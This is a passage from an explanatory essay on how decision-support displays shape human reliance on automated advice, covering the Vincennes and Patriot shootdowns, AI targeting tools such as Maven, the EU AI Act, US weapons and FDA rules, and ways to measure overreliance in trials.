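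The crew had some evidence that the aircraft was not hostile. One officer stood up and told the captain that it might be commercial, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge him. The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable, but the flight was late. On a nearby frigate, USS Sides, some of the crew took the aircraft for an airliner, and the captain judged it harmless. This difference is not a fair test of the two ships' displays, because the aircraft was not heading for the Sides.

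Experience may also have misled the crew. In the month before the accident, US ships in the region challenged aircraft by radio 150 times, including 125 challenges to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. But in a single week that July, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one of the region's air-traffic centres. Crews challenged aircraft that already looked suspicious, so an officer who judged the odds from past challenges would have greatly underestimated how many aircraft were airliners.

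### A climbing aircraft reported as descending

The large screens showed each aircraft's position, course and label, but could not show its altitude in real time. Altitude appeared as a number on a small text readout at each console. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to compare the number with an earlier one. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, quotes a description of controllers making this comparison "in their heads, on scratch pads, or on a calculator".

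The data tapes show that the airliner climbed steadily until the missiles hit it. The altitudes that crew members later remembered were very different.

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes | Altitudes crew members remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 ft | 12,000 ft |
| 22 | 9,200 ft | 10,300 ft |
| 15 | 11,000 ft | 7,700 ft; 11,000 ft |
| 10 (missile launch) | 12,950 ft | 7,800 ft; 10,000 ft and falling |

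Memories formed after the event may explain some of these differences. The aircraft was at 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the first missile hit it, as it fell into the sea. But the crew had reported a descent before the captain fired. According to Fogarty, the altitudes that reached the captain were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. The tactical information coordinator, who passed information to the senior officers, then began reporting that the aircraft was descending. The captain decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds later.

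Fogarty suggests that the coordinator either called out only the distance, which others took for altitude, or mixed up the two numbers on his readout. The figures fit this explanation well. At 12 miles the aircraft was at 12,370 feet, so "twelve" described both its distance and its altitude in thousands of feet. From then on, the distance fell and the altitude rose. General George Crist, who reviewed the report as head of US Central Command, describes the reported descent as 1,000 feet per mile, which is exactly the rate a listener would have heard if the coordinator was counting down the miles. However, the coordinator testified that he had reported a falling altitude.

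The crew may also have confused the airliner with another aircraft because the system changed the airliner's number from 4474 to 4131. By the time the airliner was about 20 miles away, 4474 belonged to another aircraft, 110 miles from the ship and flying at 448 knots. One crew member selected that aircraft for five seconds. The ship later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, although the tapes recorded about 380. Somebody who looked up the old number could have read out the wrong aircraft's speed, and perhaps its altitude. Fogarty found that no other aircraft shared the number 4131, but this does not rule out confusion over the old number.

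### How much the display explains

The display made it hard to see a trend, but that does not explain why the coordinator reported the opposite of what his readout showed. Crist concluded that the coordinator could not have been reading the altitude from it. Navy medical advisers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. The coordinator was sure that an F-14 was attacking and worried that the fight with the gunboats was distracting his superiors.

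The captain's air-warfare adviser passed on the report of a descent without looking at the readout in front of him. He testified that he trusted the people he worked with. The captain was watching the gunboats on his own display and relied on the adviser for the situation in the air. Meanwhile, one of the ship's guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots had thrown books and loose equipment onto the floor.

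The crew believed each other instead of the computer, so this was not automation bias. Fogarty writes that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. Still, if the shared screen had shown the aircraft climbing, anyone looking at it could have corrected the coordinator.

The reviewers disagreed about whether a clearer altitude display would have saved the airliner. Crist thought the final report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive, because the aircraft was heading for the ship, had not answered repeated warnings and, even at 13,000 feet, was low enough to attack within the next nine miles. He still wanted the large screen to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on that screen and asked the Navy to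 find a way to make the transponder readout follow the selected aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays.

Cummings blames the interface more than the inquiry did, attributing the accident to a poorly designed display. She writes that the airliner was climbing away from the ship, but it was getting closer as it climbed, which is one reason a correct altitude might not have reassured the captain.

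### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The Patriot system mistook the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile.

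Unlike Aegis on the Vincennes, the Patriot system gave its operators wrong information. Cummings writes that its displays were confusing and often incorrect, and that operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution and lacked training for such a complex system. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software.

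An operator would have ten seconds to notice the classification, doubt it and find evidence against it. Changing the colour or shape of the symbol would help little. The display would have to show contrary evidence, such as a speed too low for a ballistic missile, beside the classification, and an operator who had learned to trust the software might still not look at it.

### The US Navy's answer to the Vincennes

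After the Vincennes accident, the Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, trace it to two opposite mistakes. The captain of the Vincennes fired at a harmless aircraft. A year earlier, the captain of another American ship, USS Stark, had held his fire because he thought an approaching Iraqi aircraft was no threat, and it attacked, killing members of his crew. To reduce both mistakes, a display had to help crews tell threats from other aircraft, because one that only made captains slower to fire would prevent the first mistake but make the second more likely.

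The researchers first tested officers with a simulation of the Navy's existing displays. The officers worked in six pairs, with one as captain and the other as tactical action officer, and other Navy personnel played the rest of the team. Each pair went through four scenarios of about 25 minutes. Each scenario had 11 to 14 aircraft or ships that needed attention and many others in the background.

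The pairs made an average of 14 serious errors, apparently in each scenario, and took only about half of the actions the rules of engagement required. Most errors were failures to act, such as not defending the ship when an aircraft came close enough to fire at it. Officers also forgot whether they had already warned an aircraft, confused one aircraft with another and reported that an aircraft had turned away when it was still approaching. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, concluded that the existing systems did not serve experienced officers well.

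Hutchins and colleagues attribute many of the errors to limits of memory and attention. An officer might watch three or four aircraft in a minute, each with up to a dozen changing facts. To realise that an aircraft at 10,000 feet was descending rapidly, the officer might have to remember that it had been at 14,000 feet. This explanation is plausible, but these first tests did not compare different displays or workloads, so they could not show how many errors a better display would prevent.

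The programme also drew on a study of how officers on Aegis ships made 183 decisions in 14 real incidents (Kaempf, Wolf and Miller, 1993). Of these decisions, 103 were about what was happening and 80 were about what to do. Officers reached about 87% of their assessments by recognising a familiar pattern, and the rest by building a story that linked the facts. When choosing an action, they compared several options in only 5% of cases.

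The prototype display was therefore mainly a status display. Its features were meant to reduce specific demands on the officers:

| What officers had to do | What the prototype showed |
|---|---|
| Remember earlier altitudes and speeds | A graph of the aircraft's past movements |
| Recall the range of each weapon | Weapon ranges drawn on the same graph |
| Decide which aircraft needed attention first | A priority list with alerts |
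| Remember warnings given and actions still to take | A list of past and due actions |
| Notice gaps in the evidence | The basis for the assessment, with missing data highlighted |

On such a graph, the Iranian airliner would have appeared as a rising line, from 2,500 feet at 44 miles to nearly 13,000 feet at 10 miles. Operators would not have had to subtract one number from another to see that it was climbing, and it would have been much harder to mistake distance for altitude.

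A display that supports the way experts already think, by helping them match patterns faster, could also help them reach the wrong match faster. The crew of the Vincennes saw what they believed was a fighter ignoring warnings and diving towards the ship, which matched the pattern of an attack. Showing which evidence is missing is a partial safeguard, but it would not have removed the false "F-14" label unless the display also showed where the label came from.

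In later tests, officers using the prototype needed fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified more of the important aircraft early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats than officers did without it. The prototype combined several features, so this comparison does not show which of them helped. It is also weak evidence about mistaken shootings, which were too rare to measure. In the first tests, with the old displays, officers wrongly fired on an aircraft only twice in 24 runs. Both counted as mistakes because the officers had skipped a required step, such as a warning, and the aircraft were not necessarily harmless.

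### Can an interface make people feel less responsible?

Cummings argues that an interface can be dangerous even when operators read it correctly, because it can act as a moral buffer, a psychological distance that lets people feel less responsible for the harm they cause. Her main premises are that people harm others more readily from a distance and that they treat computers as partly responsible for decisions.

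For the first, she cites Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter told people to give someone else what they believed were electric shocks. By her figures, 70% refused when they could see the victim, but only 35% when they could not. She also cites the military psychologist Dave Grossman, who found almost no cases of soldiers refusing to fire from long range, but many in hand-to-hand combat.

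This evidence is about distance from the victim, and a missile crew 1,000 miles away is distant whatever its screen looks like. It supports concern about remote weapons more than it supports any particular interface design. A screen can also make the victim seem closer, because a drone's camera may show its operator a person whom a bomber crew would never have seen.

The evidence for the second premise is weaker. Friedman and Millett studied 29 male computer science students who discussed who was to blame when computers made mistakes, and some held the computers at least partly responsible. Pilots also ask "Why did it do that?" about their automation, but people say similar things about cars without blaming them for accidents. In another experiment that Cummings cites, 39 of 40 people followed wrong instructions from an automated aid even though they could have checked them. This is strong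 evidence of automation bias, but it does not show that those people felt less responsible.

Cummings gives two examples of interfaces that might act as buffers. One is APACHE, hospital software that helps doctors judge when further treatment is futile. Its designers meant it only to give advice, but she fears that overworked staff might treat its output as the decision and say that the computer chose to end life support. The other is a military planning tool whose help feature is a cheerful cartoon dog. She thinks the dog could make planning an attack feel like a game. She reports no cases of doctors reasoning this way and no comparison of planners who worked with and without the dog.

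Researchers could easily compare the dog with a plain help button. They could give planners the same tool with one or the other, include some plans that would hit a civilian building, and record how many of those plans the planners approved and how responsible they felt. If the dog changed neither result, it would not be a moral buffer, even if it was in bad taste.

In the best experiment Cummings cites, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some participants in a flight simulation that they would have to justify their performance. Those participants made fewer errors of both commission and omission than the others. So a sense of responsibility can make people check automation more carefully, and an interface that weakened it could do real harm. But the experiment did not test whether interfaces weaken it.

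Cummings suggests involving as few people as possible in a decision, because people in groups often feel less responsible. On the Vincennes, the captain relied on his adviser, who relied on the coordinator and the identification supervisor. A shorter chain might have made each of them check more. But a smaller team might not have included the officer who suggested that the aircraft was commercial. The crew also showed little sign of emotional distance. The coordinator was shouting by the end, and fear explains his behaviour better than detachment.

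### What AI targeting displays show

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir makes for US forces, combines satellite images, drone video and other data on one map. Katrina Manson's Bloomberg article *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024) describes yellow outlines around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces or places that the military must not strike. A soldier used to the standard map colours could read a yellow outline as only "unknown" rather than "possible target". After a person approved a target, the software could send the decision to a weapon.

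One user told Manson that with Maven he could approve up to 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it. He described his part in the process as "Accept. Accept. Accept." Manson reported that soldiers in the user's unit correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. The models have probably improved since then, but approving targets this quickly would be worrying with a system that made so many mistakes.

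Palantir says that its software speeds up decisions and leaves people in control, but how much control they have depends on what they check before they click. No public evidence shows how Maven's display affects approvals. Outsiders do not know how often officers reject a marked target, or whether they would reject more if the outlines were grey, the software showed its confidence, or officers had to record their own judgement first. The experiments on marks and confidence suggest that such changes could matter, but they tested students and radiologists, who may respond differently from trained targeting staff.

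In 2024, *+972 Magazine* reported that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts examined each target independently. Even if the officers' account is right, it does not show that the display caused the quick approvals, because orders and pressure to find more targets could have had the same effect.

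### Saving time or losing judgement

The military case for these systems is that people cannot keep up with the information without them. Crowe made this case for Aegis, arguing that its long-range radar gave crews more time to gather data and make considered judgements. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2024) examined the use of Maven by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. It reported that about 20 people using the software could match the output of a targeting cell that had needed some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Having fewer tired people copy coordinates between systems should also reduce copying errors. But the staffing comparison is based on output, so it does not show whether the software helps people choose targets better.

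Critics focus on how AI decision support affects the person who approves the target. Arthur Holland Michel's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), commissioned by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), examines how computer tools can shape a decision to use force even when a person formally makes it. In *Human-Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), Ioana Puscas of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) treats the interface as a central part of human control, but warns that good design cannot replace training or make up for an unsuitable system. The legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo (2025) argue that the speed and scale of AI-supported targeting can erode the human judgement that the law of war requires, including the judgement needed to fulfil the duty to take precautions to protect civilians.

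The two sides disagree less about the software than about how armed forces will use the time it saves. Suppose a unit has to review 30 targets in an hour, and Maven cuts the work on each from two minutes to 45 seconds. The unit saves 37.5 minutes, enough to spend another 75 seconds per target looking for contrary evidence. If its commander instead asks for 80 targets in the hour, the unit has no time for extra checks, even if the display is the same.

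## Legal requirements and tests for interfaces

A rule could limit how many targets an officer may approve in an hour. It could also limit overreliance, for example by requiring evidence that operators accept no more than a fifth of a system's wrong advice. The EU's AI Act, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and US guidance on medical decision support all deal with interfaces, but none sets a measurable limit on overreliance.

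### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides duties between providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, the organisations that use it. Its interface rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are used for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring or identifying people from their faces at a distance. Others belong to products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

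*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to interpret a system's output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The system must also enable them to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias.

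Awareness may not change what operators do, as Vicente and Matute's third experiment suggested. A provider could claim to meet the awareness requirement by including a paragraph about automation bias in the manual. A regulator could reply that the article also demands effective oversight, which a paragraph does not guarantee. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, describes responsibility for automation bias as divided asymmetrically between providers and deployers. Neither can prevent it alone, because the provider designs the display and the deployer decides how many cases each operator handles.

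Article 14 also does not specify how much work an override may take, so a system could still make refusing advice much slower than accepting it.

The article is more exact about remotely identifying people from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before a deployer acts on it. The EU or a member state can waive this by law for police, migration, border and asylum work if it considers the requirement disproportionate. It matters that the two people verify the match separately. If each accepts 40% of wrong matches, 16% get past both when they judge independently, but 40% do when the second always copies the first.

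The European Commission's *Article 13* requires that deployers be able to interpret a system's output, and that the instructions state the system's accuracy and the circumstances that could affect it. For a display with coloured bands, the instructions should presumably explain what each colour means and give the thresholds that separate them.

The accuracy figure describes only the system, so a provider can report 95% accuracy for a detector even if radiologists accept nearly all of its errors. But the instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances of use that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider whose own tests showed that operators accepted most wrong outputs would arguably have to disclose that result, which gives some providers a reason not to run the tests.

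Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that would help providers comply were late. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI used for the purposes listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The amendment did not change the wording of either article.

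The AI Act will not apply to most of the displays in the previous section because it excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (quoted in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*).

### American rules for weapons and medical software

The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive also requires realistic testing, but it does not define "appropriate" or limit how often operators may accept a wrong identification.

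An interface can be easy to understand and still mislead its operator. For example, a Patriot screen that clearly labelled the British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile would have been easy to read but wrong. How far the directive applies to software such as Maven, which can send decisions to a weapon but is not a weapon itself, is also less clear.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device unless it meets four legal criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets these criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information such as patient records, and it must support a professional's decision without directing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms fails the first criterion,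 so it counts as a device regardless of how good its display is.

FDA (2026) recommends meeting the criterion on independent review with a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the studies that validated it. The output should also show relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. The most useful information should come first to avoid overloading the reader. Software for urgent decisions cannot meet this criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time for an independent review.

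The FDA issued its current guidance on 29 January 2026, replacing a version that was three weeks old. Automation bias and time pressure remain in the guidance as part of the criterion on independent review, although JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reported that the 2026 revision no longer uses them to decide whether software merely supports a professional. The guidance more clearly loosens the rules for software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. The doctor then sees only the option that the developer judged appropriate.

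The guidance is not binding and says only that developers may "in some cases" need to test usability. Whether software qualifies under the law also depends on what it is intended to do. A program that explains its recommendations well could therefore qualify even if busy doctors accepted every one without reading the explanations.

### A test that isolates the display

To find out how a display affects decisions, researchers should change only the display. They can record the model's outputs on a set of cases and replay them through each version of the interface. If developers improve the model while redesigning the screen, researchers can't tell which change helped.

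Testers should randomly assign each operator to one display, or have each operator use both, with different cases on each and in an order that varies between operators. Varying the order prevents practice from favouring whichever display comes last, as it may have favoured the box in Bernstein and colleagues' X-ray study.

The test cases must include a known number of wrong recommendations, both false alarms and missed threats. Some of these errors should take a careful operator effort to catch, because a test with only obvious mistakes would make even a poor display look safe. The researchers also need to know the right answers from a source other than the model, such as a biopsy or a physical search of the parcel.

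Tests of an interface should also measure how well operators do without advice, since the better of two displays may still lead to worse decisions than no advice. The participants should be people trained for the job, working at its normal pace. If mailroom staff usually have six seconds per parcel, a test that gives them a minute will probably overstate how many errors they catch.

Suppose such a test has 200 yes-or-no cases, and the model's recommendation is right in 160 of them. With display A, operators accept 144 of the right recommendations and 28 of the wrong ones. With display B, they accept 136 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones. Without recommendations, operators would be right in 70% of the cases the model gets right and 70% of those it gets wrong.

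| | No advice | Display A | Display B | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as right advice (of 160) | 112 | 144 | 136 | 160 |
| Same answer as wrong advice (of 40) | 12 | 28 | 16 | 40 |
| Agreement with the advice | 62% | 86% | 76% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| Overreliance | – | 70% | 40% | 100% |
| Underreliance | – | 10% | 15% | 0% |

An operator who rejects wrong advice in a yes-or-no case gets the answer right. Operators therefore make 144 + 12 = 156 correct decisions (78%) with display A and 136 + 24 = 160 (80%) with display B. They agree with the advice more often with display A but make slightly worse decisions, so a company that judged its displays by acceptance rates would choose the wrong one.

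Operators are more accurate with either display than with no advice, but no more accurate than if they accepted every recommendation. With display B, they reject 24 wrong recommendations and 24 right ones, so their judgement doesn't improve overall accuracy.

The difference in accuracy could also be chance. If each figure comes from 200 independent decisions, a gap of two points is only half its standard error. Researchers would need about 6,500 decisions with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The gap in overreliance, 70% against 40%, is nearly three standard errors and much less likely to be chance. A modest trial can therefore show that a display changes the kind of mistakes operators make, even if it is too small to show that they make fewer.

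The example also shows that a legal limit on overreliance would not be enough by itself. A limit of 50% would rule out display A and allow display B, but it would also allow a display so confusing that operators ignored it. A regulator would have to limit underreliance too, or require that operators do better with the system than without it. The regulator would also have to specify the test cases, because a provider could meet almost any limit by testing operators only on errors that are easy to spot.

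### Trust, reliance and influence

A questionnaire takes much less work than recording 6,500 decisions, but it does not measure those decisions. Operators might rate their trust in display A at 6 out of 7 and in display B at only 5, and the figures in the table would stay the same. Ratings also failed to match decisions in the experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Wiczorek and Meyer.

Researchers cannot observe trust directly, so they have to infer it from what people say, what they do or how their bodies respond, as Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) explain in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*. A rating gives one number for an attitude that varies over time and between situations. Kohn and colleagues also criticise the many researchers who write their own questions without checking that the questions measure trust.

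*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) concludes that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Questionnaires can still help explain a result, such as whether operators rejected good advice because they found the display confusing or because they thought the model was poor.

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI when they should. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight how often they switched to its answer, but neither measure shows whether the AI's advice was right.

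Ten of the experiments used a pair of measures proposed by Schemmer and colleagues in 2023, which require people to answer once before they see the advice:

Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

Suppose the operators in the example first give the answers in the "no advice" column, and never change an answer that matches the advice. They start with 48 wrong answers where the advice is right and 28 right answers where the advice is wrong. With display A, they correct 32 of the 48 (67%) and keep 12 of the 28 (43%). With display B, they correct 24 of the 48 (50%) and keep 24 of the 28 (86%).

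These measures exclude cases in which the operator and the AI agreed from the start. This is an advantage because the display may have had no effect on that agreement. In the example, operators who never see the advice still match it 62% of the time.

For numerical estimates, researchers can measure how far people move towards the advice:

Weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

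The analyst in the earlier example of anchoring gave the advice a weight of one-third.

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, argue for measuring influence, meaning the power of a system's output to change a person's decision, opinion or confidence. A doctor who keeps a diagnosis but becomes much surer of it has been influenced, but counting changed diagnoses would miss this. They applied their measures to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions.

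Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of decisions, but the effect of the advice on the quality of decisions varied widely. One of the measures compares how often people keep a wrong answer against right advice with how often they correct it:

Self-anchoring = [k / (N − k)] ÷ [c / (N − c)]

k is the number of wrong answers kept despite right advice, c is the number corrected and N is the total number of decisions. A value above 1 means people stayed wrong more often than they corrected themselves. Display A would score 0.46 and display B exactly 1. In Campagner and colleagues' study of MRI scans the value was 6.94, so these clinicians did not use most of the advice that could have helped them. A high rate of agreement would have hidden this, because clinicians can agree with the AI on easy cases while ignoring it on hard ones.

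Asking for a first answer, however, is itself a form of cognitive forcing, and Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists rarely changed an answer once they had recorded it. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review had people answer first, so their results may understate the influence of a display that shows advice at once, as most real ones do. A trial of such a display should measure unaided performance in a separate group, or in the same operators several weeks earlier. Researchers then cannot see individual changes of mind, but they can still compare accuracy, overreliance and underreliance.

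### From the experiment to the job

Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay people or online workers, seven used a simulated AI, and nearly half gave people tasks unrelated to their expertise. Experiments with volunteers can show that a display affects decisions, but the effect may not be the same size among trained operators. Trained operators know more and can catch more errors, but they may also have heavier workloads and months of experience with a system that is nearly always right.

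Most experiments contain far more wrong advice than a good system would give, because errors would otherwise be too rare to study. If the advice is wrong in 2% of cases, a test with 200 cases contains only about four errors, and researchers would need 2,000 cases to observe 40.

Which display is more accurate depends on how often the advice is wrong. In the example, the advice is wrong 20% of the time and display B is more accurate. If the advice were wrong only 5% of the time and operators accepted right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, accuracy would be 87% with display A and about 84% with display B. Display A is more accurate whenever fewer than one recommendation in seven is wrong. At an error rate of 5%, display B would still be the safer choice if accepting a wrong recommendation were more than about 3.2 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

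The acceptance rates would probably change too. Moher and colleagues found that people missed more uncircled targets when the circle was usually right, so operators who see many errors in a test are likely to be more careful than at work. Researchers can reduce this problem by starting with a long run of cases at the real error rate and measuring overreliance only on later errors.

Short tests also cannot show which habits operators will form. Raees and Papangelis note that most of the experiments treated reliance as fixed, and few tracked how it changed as people gained experience with a system.

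Text from a language model needs a different test, because an operator can accept one sentence, rewrite another and delete a third. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have done little to develop measures for this. Testers could plant errors in a draft report, then count how many remain in the operator's final version and how many correct statements the operator removed.

The best evidence would come from trials in real workplaces, with displays assigned at random to different shifts or wards, but such trials are rare. Campagner and colleagues cite only limited evidence that AI support improves outcomes such as patients' health. Planting wrong advice in real work is dangerous unless the software corrects it before anyone acts. Airport security uses a safer version of this method. Scanners insert pictures of weapons into images of real bags, then show the screener a message that the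 weapon was not real.

A workplace trial must also establish which decisions were correct. If mailroom staff open only the parcels they reject, they will discover their false alarms but not the threats they let through. The organisation would also have to open a random sample of the accepted parcels. If threats are rare, that sample may have to be very large to include even one.
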